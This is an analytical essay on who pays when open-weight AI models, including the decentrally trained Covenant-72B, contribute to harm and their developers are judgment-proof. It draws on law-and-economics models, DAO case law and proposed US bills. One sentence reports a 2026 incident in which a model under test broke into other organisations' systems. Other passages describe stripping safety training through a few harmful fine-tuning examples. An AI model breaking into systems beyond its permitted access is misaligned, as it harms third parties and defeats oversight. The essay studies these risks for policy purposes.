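# Liability for AI harms when open-weight developers cannot pay

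## Open AI collectives and how liability is meant to make developers careful

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Large technology firms, start-ups, charities and loose groups of strangers all release such models. When a model contributes to serious harm, the usual legal remedy is a lawsuit for damages, and the prospect of being sued gives developers a reason to be careful. This remedy works badly against a developer that is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages a court could award, even if it could pay part of them.

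The difficulty is greatest with open collectives, which build a model from many people's contributions of code, data or computing power. These groups have few shared assets and often no legal entity. At least one has already produced a large model.

### The case of Covenant-72B

In March 2026 the company Covenant AI released Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Most models of that size are trained in one firm's data centres, but outside contributors trained this one on their own machines, exchanging results over ordinary internet connections. The company wrote in its progress report, *Checkpoint-One*, "Anyone in the world can participate freely, with no approval process required".

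The work ran on Bittensor, a network built around a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep in common) with its own digital currency, TAO. Bittensor hosts many projects, called subnets, and Covenant AI ran Subnet 3. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. In each round, every contributor trained a copy of the model for about twenty minutes on an assigned portion of the data, then uploaded a compressed record of the changes. A program called Gauntlet scored the uploads by checking whether they improved the model, and selected the best. All contributors then merged the selected changes into their copies and began the next round. Contributors earned tokens for useful work. An earlier and much smaller run had used the same reward system, and Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* that they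 had "no control over the users that can register".

Sources differ on the number of contributors. Covenant AI's official model card, *Covenant-72B*, lists "20+", and Clark, in the AI newsletter *ImportAI 449*, wrote of about 20. The technical paper explains most of the difference. Lidin and colleagues capped each round at 20 contributors and averaged 16.9, but people came and went, and at least 70 different accounts submitted changes to the model over the whole run. They call 70 a minimum because an account can change hands. One person might also have held several accounts, which would make the number of people lower. A lawyer trying to identify the model's makers would start with a list of account numbers.

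Two teams then turned the raw model into one that could hold a conversation. Covenant AI trained it further and published the result as Covenant-72B-Chat. Gradients, a separate project on Subnet 56, took a checkpoint (a saved copy of the unfinished model) during the main training and made its own chat version from it. *Templar and Gradients Deliver Covenant72B Production-Ready DeAI Model*, an article on TAO Daily, a news site devoted to Bittensor, presents it as a virtue that the two teams had "no private agreements". The Gradients version is a derivative model, which is one made by further training or modifying an original, or base, model.

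Covenant AI published its weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the model without paying or asking. The licence also disclaims warranties and liability as far as the law allows. That disclaimer can bind people who accept the licence, but not a stranger whom the model injures, because the stranger never agreed to it.

On 9 April 2026, a month after the release, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of keeping effective control over a supposedly decentralized network and of cutting off token payments to Covenant AI's subnets. Steeves responded but did not address the accusations. The dispute did not affect copies of the model that people had already downloaded.

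### Whom a victim could sue

Suppose a criminal modifies Covenant-72B, uses it to write software that disables a hospital's computers, and patients die. The criminal is the obvious defendant, but may be untraceable, abroad or penniless. The families' lawyers would then consider suing those who developed or distributed the model.

Covenant AI is the natural first choice of defendant because it designed the model, chose the data and put the weights online. It is unclear whether it could pay. The company has described itself as "a community", which does not specify its legal form or its assets. The only figure in circulation comes from a hostile source. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* accused the company of having "dumped $10 million on the community" as it left, apparently by selling tokens. Even if the accusation is accurate and the company kept all the money, a judgment over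 several deaths and a paralysed hospital could easily exceed $10 million.

The contributors are harder to reach. Bittensor's founding document, which *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) quotes, promises that they "can exist globally and anonymously". They may be less anonymous than that, because each contributor to Covenant-72B had to keep uploads in a storage account with the internet company Cloudflare, and a court might order Cloudflare to hand over whatever it knows about the account holders. They were not necessarily poor either, since each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, though they could have rented them. The bigger problem is showing that any one of them caused harm. Lidin and colleagues scaled every upload so that no single participant could dominate the average. The model would have come out much the same without any one contributor.

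It is unclear whether a person can sue the Bittensor network itself. American courts have begun to face this question in cases about decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, groups whose members hold blockchain tokens and use them to vote on a shared project. In *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, a buyer who had lost money on tokens sued such a group, and its defenders argued that Lido was merely software. The judge replied that Lido's alleged actions were "the actions of an entity run by people", according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, and allowed the buyer to argue that Lido was a general partnership. Partners generally face joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one of them. In an earlier case, a court had noted that token-holders of another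 group, bZx DAO, could count as partners, according to Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*. When a US financial regulator sued Ooki DAO, the court accepted that the regulator could deliver the legal papers through the group's chat box and online forum, according to Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out*.

These rulings make it harder to avoid liability by claiming that nobody is in charge, but they give the families' case only weak support. The Lido ruling decided only that the claim could proceed, and the regulator won against Ooki by default. The Lido court also noted that the complaint did not accuse one of the investors of taking part in governance. If partners must have a role in governance, the people who merely rented out computing power for tokens probably don't qualify. More likely defendants would be the three people who, according to The Block, jointly manage upgrades to Bittensor,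 and Steeves if Dare's accusations are true. But running the ledger that a project uses to pay its contributors is quite different from building the model.

Gradients is the last candidate for liability, and only if the criminal started from its version of the model. There is at least a company to name here, since Learn Bittensor's *Gradients* identifies Rayon Labs as the operator of the subnet's main validator, the machine that judges submissions. Rayon Labs could argue that the dangerous abilities were already in the base model, and Covenant AI could respond that it had no control over what Gradients did.

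None of them can recall a model once its weights are public. As Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma point out in *Untangling AI Openness*, the developer can no longer patch the copies, enforce safeguards on them or stop harmful uses.

### Distributed and decentralised training

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes separate names for two arrangements that policy writers often confuse. In distributed training, a central entity coordinates the process across several distant sites, as when OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre. Decentralised training uses computers that a community contributes and has no central coordinator. The coordinator matters for liability because it can decide against a release and a court can order it to pay.

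Covenant-72B does not fit neatly under either name. Strangers owned the computers, which sounds decentralised, but Covenant AI was clearly directing the training. It extended the training schedule when fewer contributors turned up than planned, and changed the settings when progress stalled late in the run. Kryś and colleagues would call this operational centralisation, in which an organisation directs the machines even if no single server combines their work. The same is true of INTELLECT-1, the model they use as an example of decentralised training. A start-up, Prime Intellect, ran that project and admitted only approved contributors. They concede that no training protocol was fully decentralised when they wrote, so their warning about systems with "no obvious point of accountability or intervention" concerned something people were still trying to build.

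### Four kinds of open-weight developer

Because the training method settles so little, it is more useful to sort developers by who stands behind the model and what they own.

A rich firm, such as Nvidia, Amazon or Alibaba, has a legal identity and could pay for most harms its models might cause. Its victims may still lose in court, but they will rarely go uncompensated because the firm cannot pay.

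A small company or non-profit also has a legal identity and named managers, but it lacks the money to cover a disaster. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Nous Research had raised about $50 million from investors and Prime Intellect about $20 million. Firms raise such sums to spend them, so the money may not be available to pay damages. Blockchain language can make this kind of developer look more diffuse than it is. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes training runs that programs on a blockchain coordinate "with no human intermediary", but in the same post the company announces which datasets it will mix and which model it will train next.

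Some collectives, such as the one behind Covenant-72B, have a small, known core team. The team designs the training run and publishes the result, and a changing group of contributors supplies the rest. A victim can find the core team, but perhaps not its assets.

In an anonymous network, no identifiable person would decide what to train or release. No clear example exists yet. The closest is the model that came out of Subnet 3 after Covenant AI left and Steeves rebuilt the subnet as a contest. For 70 days in the summer of 2026, independent contributors trained the current best version further however they liked and submitted the results. An automatic test replaced the best version whenever a submission was reliably better, which happened 203 times. The model card, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, does not identify the training data and includes the statement "No safety alignment is documented".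 However, it names four authors, including Steeves, and somebody had to upload the weights to Dendrite Holdings' account. A later project could omit the authors' names.

### How a tort claim works

The families would sue under tort law, which lets people recover money for wrongful harm even if they had no contract with whoever caused it. The most common tort is negligence, under which a person must pay for harm only if they failed to take due care. In the usual American account, the claimant has to prove four things.

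To be liable for negligence, the developer must first have owed a duty of care to people like the hospital's patients, whom it never met. It must have breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable developer would have, for instance by skipping a test for the ability to write destructive software. The breach must also have caused the harm, which means that the harm would not have happened without it and that the link between them is close enough for a court to hold the developer responsible even though a criminal acted in between. Finally, there must be damages, a loss that the court can express in money. The claim fails if any of these elements is missing, so a developer with ample funds may still pay nothing.

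Under strict liability, an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so the victim need not prove breach but must still prove causation and loss. Suppose a developer can run a $1 million safety test that would lead to fixes cutting the chance of a $100 million disaster from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. The test is worthwhile because it would reduce the expected harm by $3 million, from $5 million to $2 million. A court that weighs costs against risks would therefore consider skipping it negligent. Under strict liability, the developer would choose to run the test without a court assessing its care, because it would bear the whole loss.

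The two rules can lead a developer to different decisions about whether to release a model. Under negligence, a developer that has run the test owes nothing if the model still causes a disaster. It will release a model that is worth $2 million to it, because its only cost is the $1 million test. Under strict liability, it must also count the remaining $2 million of expected harm, which brings its total cost to $3 million, so it will not release the model. Economists distinguish between care (how many precautions to take) and activity (whether to release a model at all). Strict liability affects both choices, although it can also block a release that would mostly benefit other people. This calculation assumes that the developer has $100 million to lose.

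Liability is meant to deter harm, by making developers expect to pay for it, and to compensate victims afterwards. Either aim can be met without the other. A public fund could compensate the families in full without giving Covenant AI any reason to be careful, while a prison sentence might frighten developers and leave the families with nothing. An award of damages against a judgment-proof developer can fail at both. The failure of deterrence is harder to fix, because the weights have already been released by the time anyone sues.

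### Five views on what the law should do

One view is that ordinary tort law should apply to open developers as it does to everyone else, with courts working out the details case by case. A second is that those who give models away should be exempt, and the businesses that use the models commercially should pay. A third is that nobody should release a model without insurance or a bond, which is money or a guarantee that the developer puts up in advance and loses if it breaks a duty or harm occurs. A fourth is that liability should extend to the developer's suppliers, funders and hosts, who often have more money and are easier to find. A fifth is that the main safeguard should be controlling releases before harm occurs, rather than payment afterward.

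## Why a developer who cannot pay takes too little care

The comparison between negligence and strict liability assumed a developer with $100 million to lose, but open collectives have far less. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard account of how people and firms behave when they can cause more harm than they can pay for, though it is about accidents in general. One of its examples is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant capable of billions of dollars of damage. Another is a person with $30,000 who faces a possible judgment of $100,000. That person has no more reason to be careful than if the judgment were for $30,000, because either one would take everything they own.

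### Shavell's model

In the model, care, x, is the effort an injurer puts into precautions, measured in money. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as care rises, but by less with each extra dollar. An accident causes a fixed loss, L, which is larger than the injurer's assets, y.

The total cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected loss, or x + p(x)L. Efficient care is the amount that minimizes this sum. At that point, one more dollar of care would reduce the expected loss by one dollar, and further precautions would cost more than they save.

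Under strict liability, the injurer never pays more than its assets, y. If it is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome, it will minimise x + p(x)y rather than x + p(x)L. Society gains from an extra dollar of care if it cuts the probability of an accident by at least 1/L, but the injurer stops once the cut falls below 1/y, a higher threshold. If its assets are a hundredth of the possible loss, a precaution must be a hundred times as effective per dollar as society requires before the injurer will take it.

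For the same reason, the injurer engages in risky activities too often, as well as taking too few precautions when it does. An activity is worthwhile if its benefit exceeds x + p(x)L when the injurer takes efficient care, but the injurer goes ahead whenever its own benefit exceeds x + p(x)y. A larger potential disaster does not deter it more, because L is not part of its calculation. A group that would lose everything in a $100 million disaster has no extra reason to avoid a $20 billion one.

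Shavell assumes that care takes effort rather than cash, so it does not reduce the assets available to victims. He made this assumption for convenience, but it fits volunteer groups, whose precautions are largely unpaid work. *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2006) explains that some injurers may take too much care when care costs cash. A court cannot award victims money that has already been spent on safety, so a firm that liability would bankrupt effectively gets its precautions at a discount. It benefits from the discount only if the accident happens, so for a disaster with a 1 per cent chance, the discount averages one cent per dollar, which is too little to matter here.

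### A developer with $1 million

Suppose a group is about to release a model that has a 2 per cent chance of contributing to a $100 million disaster. The group's volunteers could cut that chance to 1 per cent by spending $0.5 million worth of their time testing the model and fixing the problems they find. Testing is worth it for society because it would reduce expected harm by $1 million, twice the value of their time.

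Under strict liability, testing reduces the group's own expected payment by 1 per cent of its assets. The test costs $500,000, so it saves the group money only if the group has more than $50 million. A group with $1 million would save only $10,000 in expected payments, so it skips the test.

When the group then decides whether to release the model, it expects to pay 2 per cent of $1 million, so it releases whenever its own gain exceeds $20,000. A release costs society $1.5 million if the model is tested ($0.5 million of effort and $1 million in expected harm) and $2 million if it is not. The group's threshold is therefore at least 75 times too low.

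Most of the benefits of an open-weight model go to people other than its developer, which complicates this comparison. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions researchers who could not afford to train such a model themselves, and developers who adapt one to under-resourced minority languages. If these people gain several million dollars from the release, the group is right to go ahead even though it gains little itself. It should still run the test, which saves twice its cost however useful the model is.

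### Why negligence works at lower levels of wealth

In Shavell's first proposition, injurers with very few assets take no care under strict liability, and above a certain point care rises gradually with assets. Under negligence, injurers with assets below a threshold ignore the legal standard and take only the care they would take under strict liability. At the threshold, their care jumps to the efficient level, even though they still cannot pay for the whole loss.

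The difference comes from how much an injurer gains by being careful. Testing halves the group's chance of having to pay under strict liability, but removes it entirely under negligence. Under negligence, the group therefore compares $0.5 million of effort with 2 per cent of its assets, and tests if it has more than $25 million. Shavell credits this point to Summers's *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983), which reached it in a simpler model without insurance.

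Applying both rules to developers of different sizes shows what negligence gains and what it gives up.

| Developer's assets | Strict liability: does it test? | Strict liability: it releases if its gain exceeds | Negligence: does it test? | Negligence: it releases if its gain exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No | $20,000 | No | $20,000 |
| $30 million | No | $0.6 million | Yes | $0.5 million |
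| $60 million | Yes | $1.1 million | Yes | $0.5 million |
| $100 million | Yes | $1.5 million | Yes | $0.5 million |

A developer with $30 million tests under negligence but not under strict liability. But negligence restrains release too little, even for the richest developer. Only strict liability against a developer with the full $100 million leads to the right decisions on both testing and release. For the developer with $1 million, the choice of rule makes no difference.

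The advantage of negligence may also be smaller than it looks. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, point out that Shavell's version leaves out the causation requirement, under which a careless defendant owes nothing if the accident would have happened anyway. In the example, testing prevents only half of the disasters. A developer that skipped the test would therefore expect to pay in 1 per cent of cases instead of 2 per cent, and the threshold for testing rises from $25 million to $50 million, the same as under strict liability. They prove that the two rules always lead to the same level of care when care lowers the probability of an accident and does not use up the injurer's assets.

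It is hard to know how often this defence would succeed against victims of an AI model. Victims have little information about how models work and how their developers built them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests that this could make it hard to prove that a developer was careless or that its carelessness caused the harm. If so, a developer would probably need more than $25 million before negligence liability led it to take enough care.

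### Why such developers do not buy insurance

A group with $1 million could in principle insure itself against a $100 million judgment, and would then pay for the risk in advance through its premium. But most of that premium would cover losses the group would never bear if it were uninsured. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend seven-tenths of the premium on the $70,000 they could not have paid.

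The gap is much wider for the group. Even an insurer that made no profit would have to charge $2 million to cover the untested model, or $1 million to cover the tested one. The group would have to spend everything it owns on the lower premium to remove an expected payment of $20,000. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral developer whose assets are smaller than the possible loss never buys insurance.

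A risk-averse developer, which would give up some money on average to avoid a large loss, is more willing to insure, but Shavell finds that it too buys no insurance if its assets are below a critical level. If its satisfaction rises with the square root of its wealth, a common way to represent risk aversion, a developer facing a fixed 2 per cent chance of a $100 million loss would buy insurance only if it had more than about $50.5 million. If the insurer cannot observe how careful its customers are, the critical level is higher, and developers that do buy insurance choose only partial cover.

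Under a negligence rule, nobody in the model buys insurance, because a developer that can afford the premium would do better to take due care and owe nothing. Shavell notes that risk-averse injurers might want cover if they were unsure what a court would count as due care. That is a realistic worry for AI developers, but it gives only those with assets to protect a reason to insure. Some proposals would make insurance compulsory because the poorest developers would not buy it voluntarily.

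### Precautions that limit the damage

In Shavell's model, care makes an accident less likely. Other precautions, such as lifeboats, make an accident less harmful but no less likely. An AI developer might take this kind of precaution by giving hospital security teams early access to the model, so that they could restore their computers faster after an attack. *Judgment proofness under four different precaution technologies* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2005) showed that judgment-proof injurers behave differently depending on whether a precaution reduces the probability of an accident or the harm it causes.

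In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh (2019) model injurers that take either efficient care or none. An injurer that will go bankrupt loses the same amount whether it causes twice as much harm as it can pay for or ten times as much. Reducing the harm benefits the injurer only if the damages fall below its assets. It therefore takes care only if its assets are at least equal to the harm that would remain after efficient care, plus the cost of that care divided by the probability of an accident.

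Suppose the chance of disaster is 2 per cent whatever the developer does, but spending $0.5 million on preparation would cut the harm from $100 million to $50 million. The expected saving is $1 million, the same as from testing in the earlier example. The threshold is now $75 million, which is the remaining harm of $50 million plus $25 million (the $0.5 million spent on preparation divided by the 2 per cent chance of disaster). A developer with $60 million could pay the reduced damages in full, yet it still would not prepare. Preparing would cost it $1.5 million on average, made up of $0.5 million for the preparation and $1 million in expected damages, while doing nothing would cost it 2 per cent of $60 million, or $1.2 million.

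This all-or-nothing behaviour can justify banning all judgment-proof parties. Shavell argued in 2005 that a regulator should always admit some parties that are slightly short of being able to pay, because they take only slightly too little care. In Kim and Koh's model, a developer just below the threshold takes no care, so admitting it exposes the public to the full harm. They find that a regulator should exclude everyone below the threshold if the expected harm from a careless participant is at least as large as the average gain to participants just below it. In the example, the expected harm is $2 million, and developers with slightly less than $75 million will release if they gain more than about $1.5 million. If those that release gain $2 million or less on average, the best rule is to ban every developer with less than $75 million.

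This argument has a serious gap when applied to open-weight models, because Kim and Koh count only the participant's own gain as the benefit of the activity. That is reasonable for a haulage company carrying hazardous waste, but not for a group that gives its product away. Including the benefits to users would make a ban harder to justify, perhaps much harder, but a developer's accounts don't show how large those benefits are.

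Kim and Koh also find that a regulator can do better by accepting insurance in place of assets. If the insurance were fairly priced, a developer would need only $1.5 million to meet a $75 million requirement. In their model, though, the insurer pays a fixed sum after an accident and the developer keeps whatever is left after compensating the victims, so the developer has a reason to limit the damage. Ordinary liability insurance covers only the damages, so it would not have this effect unless the insurer could check the developer's precautions.

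### What open collectives add

Shavell was thinking of power companies, hotels and drivers. An open collective differs from them in several ways, and his model accounts for some of these differences better than others.

The economic model accounts quite well for the fact that released weights cannot be recalled. In it, an injurer chooses its level of care once and then waits to see what happens, much as a developer does after releasing weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that identity checks on users and filters on their requests both depend on controlling access. Developers give up that control when they release weights, so they must concentrate on precautions that they take before release or that survive it. Websites can still remove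 copies of a dangerous model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misuse.

A precaution does less good if others can remove it after release. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. If the volunteers' fix were this fragile, their $0.5 million of work might reduce the chance of disaster only from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent. That would save $0.1 million in expected harm, so the work would not be worth doing even for a developer that could pay for all the harm. Removing dangerous material from the training data lasts longer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can be ten times as effective against later harmful training as defences added after the initial training, though it may also remove some useful abilities. The example therefore assumes that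 the volunteers find a durable fix, which may mean retraining part of the model.

Shavell's model also allows for only one accident, and in this respect it understates the problem. A released AI model could contribute to many accidents. The group would lose its $1 million in the first judgment, so later disasters would cost it nothing. A company that controls access to its model could at least withdraw it after the first disaster.

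#### Harm through other people's changes

In the model, the party that chooses the level of care also causes the accident. With open weights, another party usually comes between the developer and the accident. Tse and colleagues describe how a skilled team could strip a model's safeguards and publish the modified version for people with no special skills to download and use. Those who modify models are numerous and, according to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, often have limited resources. A victim may therefore find that neither the original developer nor whoever modified the model can pay the damages.

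Hay and Spier, in a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, model a manufacturer whose customers use its product to injure others. If the customers are all alike and cannot pay for the harm in full, the most efficient rule is for the manufacturer to pay the rest. This gives the manufacturer a reason to make the product safer, but only if the manufacturer has money, so the rule offers little help against a collective with $1 million.

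Harm may also come years after release, when the developer is hard to find or no longer exists. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who cannot pay from "disappearing" defendants, whom victims never successfully sue. In an earlier version of their paper, they discuss illnesses that appear long after exposure to a toxic substance. By then the deadline for suing may have passed, the cause may be hard to prove and the company may be insolvent. With AI models, victims may also be far from the developer, because the risks of released weights spread internationally, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns.

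Shavell's model can be extended to cover this by multiplying the developer's expected payment by the victims' chance of suing successfully. If that chance is only 40 per cent, a developer under negligence now tests only if it has more than $62.5 million, ignoring the causation defence. Under strict liability, no developer tests at all, because the test reduces even the richest one's expected payment by only $0.4 million. The largest American companies could probably pay a $20 billion judgment and many AI start-ups could not, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), but even a company that could pay has little reason to take care if courts are unlikely to hold it liable.

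#### Many contributors

Shavell's injurer is a single decision-maker, but Covenant-72B had at least 70 contributing accounts. Dividing liability among many contributors can weaken each one's incentive to take care, even if all of them can be sued. Suppose each account belonged to a different person with $1 million, and a court could collect from all of them. A single developer with the combined $70 million at stake would run the test. But a contributor who ran it alone would spend $500,000 worth of effort to reduce their own expected loss by $10,000.

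If the 70 people shared the work equally, each would contribute about $7,100 of effort and be better off. But each would gain more by leaving the work to the others, and strangers who know one another only by account number cannot easily enforce an agreement to share it. A core team could avoid this problem by including the test in its plan for the training run. Whether it has any reason to do so depends on its own assets.

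*Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules* used theory and a laboratory experiment to compare two ways of dividing damages between two firms that jointly cause harm and may be unable to pay their shares. In both the theory and the experiment, insolvency led firms to invest too little in reducing the harm. Which rule worked better depended on the firms' relative solvency. Two firms that know of each other are a much easier case than a changing group of contributors.

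#### Reputation and tokens

People contribute to open models for reputation, tokens or the project itself, often with no prospect of ordinary profit. This makes little difference to the economic model of release, because the gain can be anything the developer values. A group with $1 million in assets needs only $20,000 worth of satisfaction or prestige to go ahead with a release.

Tokens could make their holders more careful if a disaster would destroy the tokens' value, because the holders would have more to lose. This incentive lasts only while they keep the tokens, so contributors who sell soon after release keep their gain and no longer share the risk.

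Reputation is a more serious challenge to the theory, because a developer with no money can still lose its reputation. *Legal Liability when Individuals Have Moral Concerns* (Deffains and Fluet, 2013) models people who want others to believe that they care about the harm they cause. They take some precautions even without liability, but too few unless their concern is strong enough that they would compensate victims voluntarily.

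Laboratory experiments suggest that such motives matter. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart, 2012) found that participants who faced no liability invested much more in preventing harm than theory predicted, and that liability increased their investment much less than predicted. Another experiment, *Laws and Norms*, included a condition in which enforcement was too weak for the expected payment alone to deter anyone. It found that liability rules strengthened people's concern for others, and suggested that strict liability did so more than negligence. A law that cannot make a collective pay might still influence what its members consider acceptable.

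In the running example, a group with $1 million under strict liability would run the test only if a disaster would also bring its members guilt or damage to their reputations as bad for them as losing more than $49 million. Some founders who work under their own names might feel that strongly about causing deaths in a hospital. A contributor known only by an account number has much less reputation to protect, and can open another account.

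## The view that ordinary tort law should apply to open developers

The simplest course is to apply existing tort law to people who release weights, just as it applies to everyone else. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks expect existing liability law to work better than new rules. It can do so against open collectives only if victims can win in court and then collect the money.

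### Generosity as a defence

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, the legal scholar Bryan Choi (2026) argues that donating a model may be generous and very useful, but that this does not outweigh the ordinary reasons for requiring due care. He traces the common assumption that the open-source label protects developers from lawsuits to charitable immunity, an old doctrine under which charities did not have to pay for harm they caused through negligence. American courts used to defend the doctrine by arguing that damages would divert money that donors had given to treat patients or teach pupils, and that people who accepted free help accepted its risks. A federal appeals court rejected this reasoning in *Georgetown College v. Hughes* (1942), and most states later dropped the doctrine.

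Choi's argument is convincing for negligence, since a developer can avoid paying by taking due care. It is weaker for strict liability, which can block careful releases of free models that mostly benefit other people.

Legislatures have also protected donors more than courts have. In an earlier article, *Tainted Source Code*, Choi (2025) compared donated code with donated food and blood. He found that a donor's charitable motive made no difference at common law, but that legislatures later added limited safe harbours. For example, a 1996 federal law protects people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent. The Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields unpaid volunteers for many non-profits from claims of ordinary negligence, though the non-profit itself remains liable. The Act excludes anyone who receives rewards worth more than $500 a year, which probably rules out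 most of the people who trained Covenant-72B for tokens. Still, the idea that donors deserve some protection is less discredited than the history of charitable immunity suggests.

The court in *Hughes* pointed out that charities could buy insurance, and a hospital can cover the premium from fees and donations. The comparison is also difficult here, because a collective with $1 million has little reason to insure. Denying it immunity therefore makes it liable without providing any money to pay damages.

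Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, reaches the same conclusion as Choi with a different argument. His main example is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases open models, where he was a lawyer. Much of his argument concerns copyright infringement, privacy violations and breach of contract. He sees no reason to believe that open AI benefits society more than closed AI, and argues that openness does not excuse these violations or negligence.

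Atkinson would allow a safe harbour for scientific research on four conditions. The developer must be a non-profit, and its main purpose must be research rather than making products. Its licences must forbid commercial use and require people who adapt the work to share it on the same terms. Only verified researchers at non-profits may have access. No open-weight model can meet this last condition, because by definition anyone can download it. Atkinson's targets are mostly well-funded organisations, such as Meta and Hugging Face, so equal treatment would matter to them because they have money to lose.

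### Winning a case over released weights

The Apache licence on Covenant-72B would not defeat a patient's claim against the developer, because the duty of care in tort comes from the law rather than from an agreement. New York's highest court applied this principle to manufacturers in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), when it let an injured driver sue a car maker that had not sold him the car directly. The licence limits what contributors owe "to You", meaning a person or organisation using the rights it grants, so it might defeat a claim by the hospital if the hospital itself had been running the model.

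The families would also have to show that the developer owed them a duty even though a criminal did the damage. Under the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a crime does not end a defendant's liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A developer that never tested whether its model could write destructive software would struggle to argue that such software was a surprise.

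However, courts have often protected the makers of things that criminals misuse. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed people shot with illegally obtained handguns no duty of care in how they marketed their guns, partly because the makers' connection to the shootings was too remote. An open-weight developer would cite this case. The families could answer that they were suing over how the developer built the model, and that the developer could have fixed it before release.

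Eastland notes that few precedents establish who must pay when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) cause damage, or how careful their developers must be. The first families to sue would therefore face long, expensive litigation, whatever the outcome.

#### Abnormally dangerous activities

Some lawyers would avoid the argument over whether a developer was careful enough by treating advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, for which American law imposes strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Such activities are uncommon and can create large risks for other people even when done carefully.

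*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) similarly proposes strict liability, in response to a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations. Under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to work out from the latest research what reasonable care in AI looks like. Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally reserved the doctrine for risks of physical harm rather than financial loss or stolen data.

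Deaths in a hospital are physical harm, but strict liability still fits released weights badly. Porcaro suggests holding the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable, and a developer that only publishes its weights is neither. Under the current *Restatement*, strict liability also depends on whether a highly significant risk would remain even if everyone involved took reasonable care, and nobody taking reasonable care would attack the hospital. A court might therefore apply strict liability when a model escapes during testing but require proof of negligence when a criminal misuses published weights. This might not weaken deterrence, since negligence can make developers careful at lower levels of wealth than strict liability can.

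### The CLAIM Act

Congress could make such cases easier to win. On 7 October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The hospital's patients would be third parties. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan presents the bill as a way to hold developers accountable for harms "Caused by Their Agents". Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes its aim more broadly, as helping people harmed by emerging AI systems.

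A company that runs an agent on its own computers can hardly deny that the agent is its own, but if a criminal downloads the open weights of Covenant-72B, modifies them and builds an agent, Covenant AI could argue that the agent belongs to the criminal. So how far the CLAIM Act would help the families depends on whether it makes developers liable for agents that strangers build from their models.

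An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would largely settle who counts as a developer. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*, the bill covers anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a covered product for their own use or someone else's. Covenant AI would fit this definition, and so would Gradients, which made its own chat version. A volunteer who wrote part of the training code might also fit. People who only supplied computing power have a better argument that they did none of these things.

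### Collecting from a group with no legal form

If the families won, they would still have to find someone to pay. The closest precedents involve DAOs, blockchain groups whose members vote with tokens.

*CFTC v. Ooki DAO* concerned a trading service whose founders had handed control in 2021 to its token-holders, organized as a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). One founder had told the community that the founders would then be unable to do anything when regulators asked them to comply. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator of derivatives, settled with the founders and sued the DAO. That December, a federal judge in California held that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group that acts for a common purpose without forming a company, and that the CFTC could sue it. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, and in June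 2023 the judge ordered it to pay $643,542 and shut down its website.

That judgment was against the group, not any named token-holder. The founders and their company agreed to pay $250,000 in a separate settlement. The regulator treated both men as personally liable for the DAO's violations because they had voted with their tokens.

*Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, which involved the same project under an earlier name, is the most useful of these cases for AI because the claim was for negligence. A thief sent one of the project's developers a fraudulent email, gained access to the system and took about $55 million. Users who lost money blamed the group's poor security. In March 2023 another federal court in California ruled that the users had plausibly alleged a general partnership among the token-holders. The ruling exposed the defendants who held tokens, including investment firms, to a claim for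 the whole loss.

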